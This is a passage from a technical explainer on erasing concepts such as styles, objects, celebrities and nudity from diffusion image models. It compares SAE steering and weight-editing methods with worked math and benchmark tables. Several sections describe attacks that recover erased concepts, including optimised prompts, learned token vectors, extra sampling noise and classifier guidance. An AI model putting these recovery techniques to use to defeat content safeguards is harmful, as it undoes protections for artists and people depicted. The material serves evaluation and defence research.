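SAeUron with steering averages (87.16 + 85.57 + 74.14 + 43.0) / 4 = 72.47. An unedited model would score higher, at about (0 + 100 + 100 + 98) / 4 = 74.5. On SDXL Turbo, replacement raised the average from 46.15 to 64.16 (over three scores, because cross-domain retention was not available), but the classifier still recognised the object in about 86% of images. Nearly all of the gain came from cleaner pictures of objects the method had failed to erase.

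### What people saw

Because one model's assessment of artifacts is weak evidence, Cassano and colleagues also asked people in two studies. Both studies compared patch replacement with steering in SAEmnesia, so they don't directly confirm the figures for SAeUron.

For the first study, 18 people judged 150 images. By majority vote, they found artifacts in none of the unedited images, in 90.7% of those from SAEmnesia and in 10% of those with patch replacement. On the same images, Qwen2-VL found artifacts in 10%, 39.5% and 14%, respectively. It ranked the three sets in the same order as the people did but missed more than half of the damage from steering, so the 57% for SAeUron may well be too low.

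In the second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images and gave 1,183 valid answers. They preferred patch replacement in 885, preferred steering in 42, called both images bad in 231 and called both good in 25. Cassano and colleagues emphasise that replacement won 95.5% of the answers that stated a preference, but this figure leaves out the answers that called both images bad, about one in five of the total.

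With SAeUron's SAE, replacement reduced the artifact rate from 98% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and the rate for humans stayed at 31.4%. The researchers attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. Replacing patches can't produce a clean result if the SAE misses half of a dog or marks most of the picture.

A low nudity count does not by itself show that the concept was erased, because a detector also finds little nudity in badly degraded images. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 743 detections in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 18 after SAeUron and 47 after SAEmnesia with one feature. SAeUron steered 205 features to achieve its result, according to the SAEmnesia paper. SAEmnesia reduced detections to nine with two features, but used a multiplier of −600. Even the weaker one-feature version, with a multiplier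 of −49, left artifacts in 98% of the edited images. Patch replacement lowered this version's detections from 47 to 27 and its artifact rate to 39.7%. With SAeUron's SAE, patch replacement raised detections slightly, from 18 to 21.

### The dispute over robustness

Cywiński and Deja describe SAeUron as highly robust. UnlearnDiffAtk, an automated attack that optimises prompts to bring back an erased concept, barely reduced its unlearning accuracy, while the accuracy of other methods fell much more. They don't specify beside this claim whether it concerns styles or objects, but it presumably concerns styles, because they report objects separately in an appendix. That appendix shows a large drop for objects.

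The SAEmnesia paper reports that the same attack, at the same settings, reduced SAeUron's unlearning accuracy on objects from 83.7% to 34.2%, so the classifier recognised the erased object in about two-thirds of the images. The later methods' accuracy also fell a lot.

| Method, on objects | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| SAeUron, patch replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% |
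| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia, patch replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% |
| SAEParate | 94.9% | 49.7% |

Cywiński and Deja attribute most of the drop to the classifier. They argue that SAeUron removes the object without replacing it, so the classifier has nothing to recognise and its answers become largely random. The attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the classifier names the right object, which will sometimes happen by chance. As evidence, they show attacked images that don't contain the object, and report that CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403.

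This explanation is plausible, and it fits with the high rate of ruined images. But it doesn't show that the erasure of objects is robust. The size of the rise in CLIP score is hard to judge without the score of images that do contain the object. The explanation also gives reason to doubt the accuracy measured before the attack, since the same classifier was guessing then too, and a wrong guess counted as a successful erasure. Having people look for the object in a random sample of attacked images would settle the question, but none of these papers reports such a check.

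Patch replacement gives clearer pictures but no more protection, as the table shows. With SAeUron's SAE, it did slightly worse under attack. Results were much better against Ring-A-Bell, an attack that does not need the target model's weights. SAeUron fell from 82% to 79.5%, and SAEmnesia from 97.5% to 97%. Ring-A-Bell may be the more relevant test for an online service.

### Choosing features, strength and a stopping point

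A feature's score is reliable only if the images without the concept are well chosen. To erase horses, these should include donkeys and cows, because otherwise a feature for four-legged animals will look like a feature for horses. It also helps to compute the same scores for each neighbouring concept and avoid features that rank high for both. Heat maps of the remaining candidates show whether they cover the whole object or only a part, such as its head. It's best to start with the highest-ranked feature and add the next only if the concept still appears at moderate edit strengths. Nudity needed at least two features, probably because the SAE represents "naked man" and "naked woman" as separate concepts.

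**Strength.** A good starting multiplier is −1, which worked for all 50 styles. From there, you can increase the strength in small steps on prompts that you won't use in the final test, comparing the lengths of the edited activations with those from the unedited model at each step. If many are far outside the normal range, artifacts are likely, and it helps to look at the images before trusting any score. Multipliers don't transfer between SAEs because they depend on how strongly each SAE's features activate.

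An edit can also start partway through denoising. For their sample pictures, Cassano and colleagues ran SAEmnesia only in the last 25 steps, with a multiplier of −1, to reduce artifacts. Their benchmark scores come from edits at every step, mostly with stronger multipliers, so the sample pictures look better than pictures made with the benchmark settings would. Starting late can leave an object's outline in place.

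**Stopping point.** Kim and colleagues show what happens as the multiplier grows, for combinations such as dogs in a cartoon style:

| Multiplier | Target suppressed | Other objects in the style kept | Object in other styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61.4% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 79.1% |
| −3 | 86.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| −5 | 92.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| −7 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 87.9% |
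| −11 | 96.8% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |

Strengthening the edit from −1 to −3 suppresses the target in another 25% of images and lowers each kind of retention by 1.6 points. Going from −5 to −11 adds only 4 points of suppression and lowers retention by 1.8. The average barely changes after −5, so it isn't useful for choosing where to stop. A better choice is the strongest edit that stays within the limits already set for retention and ruined images. If that edit still leaves too much of the concept, patch replacement can be tried next for an object, but it makes little sense for a style, which covers the whole image and leaves no clean patches to copy.

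## Removing a concept by changing the model's weights

A company that wants to publish an edited model has to change the weights instead of attaching an SAE. Some methods train the model further, and others solve an equation for the new weights. Most baselines in new papers are still methods from 2023 and 2024, especially ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation and MACE.

### ESD: training the model away from a concept

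ESD starts from a formula for the images the edited model should make. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model generates image x without a prompt, and p(c|x) the probability that image x shows concept c. The edited model should generate x with a probability proportional to

p(x) / p(c|x)^η

An image that clearly shows a horse has a high p(c|x), so it becomes rarer, and η controls how much rarer. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image gives

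∇log p(x) − η(∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x))

Each gradient points towards more probable images. A denoiser's noise prediction is the same gradient with its sign reversed, up to a scaling factor, so the gradients can be swapped for noise predictions. That gives ESD's training target:

target = uncond − η(cond − uncond)

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a negative scale. In the earlier one-number example, the unprompted prediction was 0.2 and the prompted one 0.5. With η = 1, the target for the prompted prediction is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Guidance at 7.5 then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, where the original model gave 2.45. The word "horse" now steers the image away from horses as strongly as it used to steer it towards them. With η = 0, the word would have no effect.

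The calculation assumes that the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, but nothing in ESD's loss keeps it there. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) added a penalty for changing it. With the penalty, a classifier recognised 83.8% of other objects after an ESD erasure, up from 81.4%, but it also recognised 15.2% of the erased ones, up from 9.2%. The same penalty improved both figures for UCE and Concept Ablation.

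ESD needs only the concept's name and no training images. At each training step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised image from that name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in this image with and without the prompt, and the two predictions are combined to form the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss as the squared distance between the edited model's prediction and this target. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with one image per step.

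The effect of ESD depends on which layers are trained. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the U-Net and affects images regardless of the prompt. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also made other artists' styles lose some of their character, while ESD-x left those styles nearly intact. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore recommends ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images without being mentioned in the prompt.

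To test style erasure, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly more than genuine works by similar artists, and pictures made after ESD-x had erased the style averaged 1.12. ESD-u cut the number of images flagged for nudity on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134.

Objects were harder to erase. When the researchers used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Churches were still recognisable in 54.2% of images, because ESD had sometimes removed the crosses and left the buildings. Raising η strengthens the erasure but does more damage to other concepts. In the nudity test, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10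 removed 92% and lowered it by 34%.

### UCE: solving for new weights

UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the cross-attention matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. Let W_old be one of these matrices and cᵢ the text vector for "Kelly McKernan". The new matrix W should turn cᵢ into whatever the old matrix produced for a replacement such as "art". Call that output vᵢ*. The new matrix should also treat every concept cⱼ on a list of preserved concepts as before. UCE minimises the total squared error:

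Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σᵢ (Wcᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ (Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

Moving the terms with W to one side gives the answer directly:

W = (Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

With only a few concepts, the matrix in the second bracket cannot be inverted, so practical versions add a term that makes it invertible, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains.

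A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose W_old is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let (1, 0) be "horse", (0, 1) be its replacement "cow", and (0.6, 0.8) be "donkey", which should stay the same. Writing each matrix row by row:

- First bracket: [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] = [[0.36, 0.48], [1.48, 0.64]]
- Second bracket: [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]
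- Inverse of the second bracket: [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]
- Result: W = [[0, 0.75], [1, 0.25]]

The new matrix sends "horse" to (0, 1) and leaves "donkey" at (0.6, 0.8), as intended. But "cow" was not on the list of preserved concepts, and the matrix sends it to (0.75, 0.25), which is mostly the old output for "horse".

Adding it to the list helps only partly, because a 2×2 matrix can't meet three such requirements at once. The best compromise maps "horse" to (0.18, 0.82), "donkey" to (0.30, 1.10) and "cow" to (0.24, 0.76), so all three are slightly wrong. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so many more requirements can be met at once, but a long list of concepts can exceed that limit too.

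The UCE edit takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues report that, on the ten objects used to test ESD, UCE lowered accuracy on the erased object to 2.6%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 79.8%. UCE reduced images flagged for nudity by less than ESD-u did (49% versus 64%), probably because UCE changes only how the model processes the prompt.

### Other ways of training a concept out

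Concept Ablation also redirects a concept to a replacement, but does so by training the model. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) made 1,000 images from prompts about cats and used them to train the model to predict the same noise for "Grumpy Cat" (a cat famous on the internet) as for "cat". If that prediction is 0.4, and the prediction without a prompt is 0.2, guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.7 for both prompts, and the model draws an ordinary cat. ESD, by contrast, does not specify what should appear in place of the erased concept.

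Training takes about five minutes per concept. The method also cut the share of outputs that nearly copied a memorised training image from 60.1% to 0.3%. But after Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the model could still generate "The Starry Night" when the prompt gave the title. They also acknowledge that anyone with the weights can train the concept back in.

The most obvious approach is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on pictures of the concept. When Kumari and colleagues tried it, images became noisier as training continued, and related concepts degraded more than with their own method. Raising the loss pushes the model's prediction to be wrong without specifying what it should be. Pictures to forget also have a lot in common with pictures to keep, so raising the loss on one group can affect the other.

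SalUn uses gradients to find the weights most strongly associated with the concept and updates only those, which may explain why it did so little damage to other concepts on UnlearnCanvas.

A task vector is the change in weights that comes from teaching a model something. To erase a concept, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on pictures of it, then move the original weights the opposite way:

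new weights = original − α(fine-tuned − original)

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) uses 500 images, 200 training steps and α = 1.75. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 1.00 to 1.02, that weight in the erased model is 1.00 − 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.965. The method assumes that weakening a concept is the opposite of strengthening it, which is only approximately true in a nonlinear network.

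### Choosing a replacement

Many methods redirect every concept to an empty prompt or a general phrase such as "a photo". In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good choice. After each erasure, they generated 500 images for each of 25 ImageNet categories in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments.

As in the EMMA benchmark, erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related ones. Erasing English springers, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other dogs but had little effect on vehicles. Oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) were exceptions, damaged by almost any erasure. The original model could draw these only about 60% of the time, so a concept that a model draws unreliably may need checking even if it is unrelated to the target.

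The researchers then erased the same concept with seven replacements. A synonym caused the least damage but didn't erase the concept well. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept that looks different, such as a moving van for a garbage truck.

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), finds a replacement r automatically during training:

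minimise over weights, maximise over r: ‖new(concept) − old(r)‖² + λ‖new(r) − old(r)‖²

Here "new" and "old" are the noise predictions of the edited and original models. The first term is small for a synonym, so maximising it steers the search away from synonyms. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is damaging, which are usually closely related to the target. Training then lowers both terms, which redirects the target to r and protects r. The replacement can also be a mixture of several words.

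Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten objects together and measured the effect on the other five. The table gives percentages of images, averaged over four such tests.

| Method | Erased objects not recognised | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0 | 78.0 |
| ESD | 95.5 | 41.2 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 23.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4 | 44.2 |
| MACE | 99.3 | 47.4 |
| AGE | 98.1 | 73.6 |

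All five methods suppressed the targets, but only AGE came close to preserving the rest. UCE's retention of 23.4% is far below the 79.8% in its own paper, where the researchers erased one object at a time.

A closely related concept isn't always an acceptable replacement. Redirecting one living illustrator's name to another's style would give the second illustrator a reason to complain, so a general term such as "illustration" is safer, even if it does more damage to the model.

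### Erasing many concepts at once

A company might receive hundreds of requests from artists or celebrities to be removed from its model. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase different numbers of artists from a set of 1,000, up to the full set, while preserving the rest. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.06 and FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40, so the model had lost much of its general ability.

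MACE trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product it adds to the original. Training weakens the link between the concept's word and the part of the image where the concept appears. A closed-form step like UCE's then merges all the adapters into the model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but that training so many adapters takes a lot of computation.

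Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *SPEED* to combine UCE's speed with MACE's retention. UCE balances erasure against preservation, so every preserved concept can shift a little, and these shifts add up. SPEED instead requires the change in the matrix to have no effect on the preserved concepts. In the two-dimensional example, the change is W − W_old = [[−1, 0.75], [1, −0.75]], and multiplying it by the vector for "donkey" gives (0, 0). The directions that allow this form a null space.

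Each unrelated concept added to the list shrinks the null space, and in two dimensions a second one would make any edit impossible. SPEED therefore removes concepts from the list if the erasure would hardly affect them, and adds slight variations of those that remain. It also keeps the model's response to the empty prompt unchanged, because guidance uses that response at every step. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, these refinements lowered the average FID for other artists from 50.43 to 29.35.

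To compare the methods, researchers erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked whether a face detector still recognised them in the model's images. They ran the same check on 100 celebrities the model was meant to keep.

| Method | 10 erased: targets recognised | 10 erased: others recognised | 100 erased: targets recognised | 100 erased: others recognised | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
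| Original model | 92.0% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 89.7% | – |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 77.9% | 42.9% | 58.8% | 9,000 s |
| UCE | 0.2% | 71.2% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 1.6% | 87.7% | 4.8% | 80.2% | 1,736 s |
| SPEED | 1.8% | 89.1% | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.0 s |

SPEED was about 350 times as fast as MACE and kept more of the non-target celebrities, although it suppressed slightly fewer of the targets. UCE was even faster, but its CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 26.53 to 13.49, a far worse result than in its own test with 100 artists. In that test, UCE preserved 900 other artists by name, so the list of preserved concepts may account for some of the difference.

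*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems in MACE-style erasure. The number of adapters grows with the number of concepts, and erasing many celebrities makes the model worse at drawing people in general. Tu, Li and colleagues use a language model to group the targets under parent concepts, so jays, macaws and bald eagles go under "bird" and share one adapter. A hundred celebrities grouped under "person" would need one adapter instead of a hundred. To protect the parent concept, they freeze one of the adapter's two matrices in a form designed to preserve it and train only the other.

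Requests to erase concepts may also arrive one after another. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) studies how later edits interfere with earlier ones and still uses ESD-x, Concept Ablation and UCE for comparison.

### Changing less of the model

Other recent methods try to change only what is necessary to remove a concept. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues found that each concept depends on a small number of denoising steps. They use the diffusion model itself as a classifier to find these steps, then train the model to change its predictions at those steps. Extra loss terms protect the early steps and other concepts. FID improved from 9.51 to 6.74, but FID doesn't measure how completely the concept was removed.

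CoreUnlearn divides the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions into four parts. It removes only the part that changes with the wording of the prompt but not with the starting noise, since that part should represent the concept. After erasure, a classifier recognised 9.4% of the erased objects and 87.8% of other objects, down from 90.5% with the original model.

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, avoid choosing a replacement at all. They lower the probability of each image according to how strongly it shows the concept:

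new probability ∝ original probability × exp(−E(x))

The penalty E(x) is zero unless the image's CLIP similarity to the concept exceeds a threshold. Suppose a prompt for a yellow cartoon animal produces Pikachu 60% of the time, a duck 30% and a chick 10%. A penalty of 4.6 multiplies Pikachu's share by about 0.01. Once the shares are rescaled to total 100%, Pikachu appears 1.5% of the time, ducks 73.9% and chicks 24.6%. Ducks are still three times as common as chicks, whereas a method that only rewards the absence of Pikachu might produce only ducks.

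As measured by a vision-language model, TILDE suppressed 97% of the objects it was meant to erase and kept 72% of related ones, while Concept Ablation suppressed 61% and kept 91%. TILDE needs its threshold to preserve related concepts. When the researchers removed it in a test with Pikachu, retention of those concepts fell from 76% to 8%.

Some of TILDE's comparisons with older methods should be read with caution. In TILDE's test, the judge found only 1% of unrelated content intact after MACE erased a style. But when Li and colleagues used MACE to erase Van Gogh, the CLIP score on everyday captions hardly changed, from 26.53 to 26.50. Such a large difference between the two results suggests that settings played a part.

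Training settings for ESD also vary between papers. The original paper uses 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* uses 200 steps at 0.00002, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses 200 steps at 0.0001. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough idea of how far the weights can move, and the largest product is five times the smallest. Anyone comparing a new method with ESD should therefore report the settings and tune both methods equally.

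### Speed, access and undoing an edit

| Approach | Time | What it needs | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1,000 training steps per concept | The concept's name | Damage to other objects, especially with ESD-u |
| Concept Ablation | About 5 minutes per concept | Generated images and a replacement | Some damage to related concepts; weak suppression of many celebrities |
| UCE | Under a minute | Text vectors and a replacement | Severe damage when erasing many concepts |
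| MACE | About 30 minutes for 100 celebrities | One adapter per concept | Moderate damage to other celebrities |
| SPEED | 5 seconds for 100 celebrities | Text vectors, replacements and concepts to preserve | Slight damage to other celebrities |
| SAE steering | 28–59 hours to train the SAE, then no training per concept | Access to activations during generation | Frequent artifacts |

All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to an online service can't use them. The closed-form methods need the least computing power because they never run the denoiser.

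An SAE edit is the easiest to undo, since the operator can switch it off for one user or one request. Undoing a weight edit means restoring the old weights, so it's important to keep the original file and a record of every edit. An adapter is as easy to remove as an SAE until someone merges it into the weights, so it must be merged before a public release to keep users from simply removing it. Erasing a concept from a model that is already public doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

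For a named style or person, SPEED or UCE is a sensible first choice because a failed attempt wastes only seconds, leaving more time to test related concepts. For nudity, ESD-u is a better starting point. If people are likely to try to bring the concept back, none of these basic versions is enough, and methods built to resist recovery, such as RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, are worth the extra training.

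## Testing an erased model with new inputs

RECE is meant to resist recovery of an erased concept. It makes a closed-form edit, like UCE's, that targets text vectors that still produce the concept. After RECE erased an object, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew it in 4.0% of images when the prompt named it, and in 7.2% when an automated attack chose the prompt. With a learned vector in place of the name, the figure was 58.2%, so someone who tested only prompts would probably have approved an edit that left the object recoverable.

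These figures come from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which Kevin Lu, Nicky Kriplani and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The percentages below cover only the objects and give the share of images in which a classifier's top prediction was the erased object. For styles, the researchers used CLIP similarity.

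### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing churches. In avoidance, the model can still make a church, but the word "church" no longer guides it there. In destruction, churches become improbable whatever the guidance. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

p(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)

The probability of image x given the prompt c, p(x|c), is proportional to p(c|x)p(x). Avoidance changes p(c|x), the factor that guidance amplifies. Destruction lowers p(x), the probability of the image without any prompt, for every image of a church.

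Suppose 1% of a model's unprompted images contain a church, and the prompt "church" multiplies the weight of those images by 1,000. Churches then have a weight of 10 against 0.99 for everything else, so they appear in 91% of images. An avoidance edit might cut the prompt's multiplier to 0.1, leaving churches in 0.1% of images. But 1% of unprompted images still contain a church, so any other input with a multiplier of 1,000 produces churches in 91% of images. A destructive edit might keep the prompt's multiplier at 1,000 and cut the unprompted share to one in ten million. The prompt then produces churches in 0.01% of images, as does any other input with the same multiplier.

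Both edits look successful when the prompt names the church, but they should differ when a tester finds another way to guide the model. UCE and ESD change the model's response to the prompt, so they should produce avoidance. Gradient ascent works directly on pictures of the concept, so its result should be closer to destruction.

The images a model produces in place of an erased concept are another clue. Lu and colleagues prompted models with an erased concept's name at several stages of the erasure. With ESD, the images changed abruptly and then varied widely, much like unprompted images. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the concept degraded gradually into something similar. This check needs no special tools, but it relies on judging how varied the images are, so it's better for forming a hypothesis than for confirming one.

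### Replacing the name with a learned vector

Before the text encoder processes a prompt, it looks up a vector for each token. Most possible vectors belong to no token, so nobody can reach them by typing. Textual inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from pictures, searches this larger space. It adjusts one vector v until the denoiser predicts the noise in pictures of the concept as well as possible:

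loss(v) = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, v, t)‖²

This is the ordinary training loss, but training changes only v. All the model's weights stay frozen, as *PROBE* (2026) explains in adapting the technique to erased video models. The tester then uses v in a prompt in place of the word "church". Lu and colleagues trained each vector on 100 images for 3,000 steps.

The tests also included UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt attack that other researchers used on SAeUron. The table's last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that the edit was supposed to keep.

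| Method | Concept named | Optimised prompt | Learned vector | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

UCE's score rose from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the 75.0% it scored on unerased concepts. With the right vector, the model could draw the erased objects almost as well as any others. ESD-x gave similar results. STEREO, which trains the model against inputs that bring the concept back, rose only to 6.3%.

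The search might have created the concept instead of finding it. The vector has only 768 numbers, too few to store what churches look like in all their variety, but it might combine things the model can still generate, such as stone walls and a spire. The model erased by gradient ascent provides a partial check. The same search, with the same number of pictures, recovered almost nothing from it, so the search can't produce a church from just any set of weights.

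Researchers still need to inspect the recovered pictures because, as PROBE notes, a learned vector may capture things that usually accompany a concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a vector trained on parachutes might mostly capture blue sky.

The three methods with the lowest recovery also did the most damage to other concepts, so some of their apparent robustness may just be poor image quality. Poor quality can't fully explain it, because models erased with gradient ascent still generated other concepts in about half of the images and the erased ones in under 1%.

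ESD may also be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, because Lu and colleagues gave it less training than its original paper did.

### Finishing an image that the original model began

In another probe, the original model runs the first five or ten of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model runs the rest. The image is still very noisy at the handover, but the position of the church may already be set. The edited model can either complete the church or turn it into something else. The probe uses the ordinary prompt and requires no training.

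| Method | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

STEREO never drew the erased objects when the prompt named them, and it resisted the learned vector. But when the original model ran the first ten steps, STEREO completed the objects in 21.2% of images. Its CLIP similarity, measured across the objects and the three styles, rose from 19.6 with the plain prompt to 27.8 with those ten steps. The original model scored 30.2 when it generated the whole image.

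The original model's ten steps were not enough to determine the result. If they had been, gradient ascent should also have scored well, but it reached only 3.2%. General damage doesn't explain the difference between gradient ascent and STEREO either, because they did almost equally badly on other concepts (52.2% and 52.8%). STEREO seems to have kept some ability to draw the details of an erased object once the layout is there.

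The result of this probe is relevant to ordinary use because many image tools have an image-to-image mode, which adds noise to a user's picture and has the model finish it. An erased model in such a tool will regularly receive partly formed images. The probe would not be useful as an attack, since anyone who has the original model can use that model to generate a church.

### Filling in a masked picture

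In the inpainting probe, the edited model receives a picture of the erased concept with the middle missing and has to fill the gap. At first sight, every method fails badly:

| Model | Object recognised | CLIP similarity of the filled area |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7% | 29.5 |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 |
| Task vector | 66.8% | 25.9 |
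| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 |

The first column is misleading because the classifier is applied to the whole picture. The mask is 225×225 pixels in a 512×512 image, or only 19% of the area. A masked church still has its roof, its spire and perhaps a churchyard, so a classifier may recognise it whatever the model puts in the gap. This probably explains why even gradient ascent scored 61.7% here, after scoring 3.2% or less with the learned vector and the half-finished images.

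Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how often the classifier recognises the object when the gap is blank or filled with grass. If that figure were 60%, gradient ascent's 61.7% would be almost no evidence that the model had filled the gap with the object.

The second column is more informative because Lu and colleagues computed CLIP similarity on the filled area alone. All the edited models scored below the original, with STEREO lowest. ESD-u scored close to UCE in the first column but three points lower in the second. Models edited with task vectors resisted the learned vector and the half-finished images, but Lu and colleagues found that they still filled in recognisable objects. Someone repeating the probe could have people judge the cropped filled area instead of relying on CLIP.

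### Adding noise during generation

A sampler can add fresh noise at each step or follow a fixed path from the starting noise. Erased models usually look best with a fixed path. The noise probe does the opposite and adds more noise than normal, so that the image can drift away from the route the edit blocks:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √|1 − ᾱₜ₋₁ − ησₜ²| · ε̂ + ησₜ · z

Here x̂₀ is the model's current estimate of the clean image, ε̂ is its noise prediction and z is fresh random noise. Setting η to 0 gives the fixed path, and setting it to 1 gives an ordinary amount of randomness. The probe uses values of η up to 1.85, which can make the number under the square root negative, so the formula takes that number's absolute value.

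Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that adding noise gives an erased concept some chance of appearing. The argument assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, which is what a tester wants to find out. The chance could also be vanishingly small, so the real evidence is the experiment.

| Sampler | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Ordinary randomness (η = 1) | 18.3% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
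| Extra noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% |

For UCE, most of the recovery came from switching to an ordinary random sampler, and the extra noise added less than four points. Many users choose their own sampler, so a test that uses only the fixed path can miss a failure they will come across by accident.

The last row also benefits from selection, because the probe generated 24 images for each prompt, using six values of η with four further noise settings, and kept the one CLIP rated closest to the concept. If a model drew a church in 4.4% of images and each attempt were independent, 24 attempts would produce at least one church 66% of the time. A fair comparison gives every sampler the same number of attempts and the same selection method.

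With the other methods, extra noise recovered 13.0% for RECE, 11.0% for task vectors, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO.

### Steering with a classifier

Lu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate, from a noisy latent, the probability that the finished image will show the erased concept. At each denoising step, they moved the latent in the direction that most increased this probability:

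new latent = latent + s · σₜ · g

The vector g is the steering direction, s sets the strength, and σₜ scales the change to the current noise level. The researchers tried 24 strengths and also combined the steering with extra noise.

| Method | Classifier guidance | Classifier guidance and extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
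| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The first few tests gave the wrong impression of both task vectors and STEREO. The result for task vectors is the most surprising. The concept appeared in only 6.2% of images with a learned vector and 6.1% with half-finished images, so it seemed nearly gone, but classifier guidance brought it back in 30.2%. STEREO again looked robust until the researchers combined two probes.

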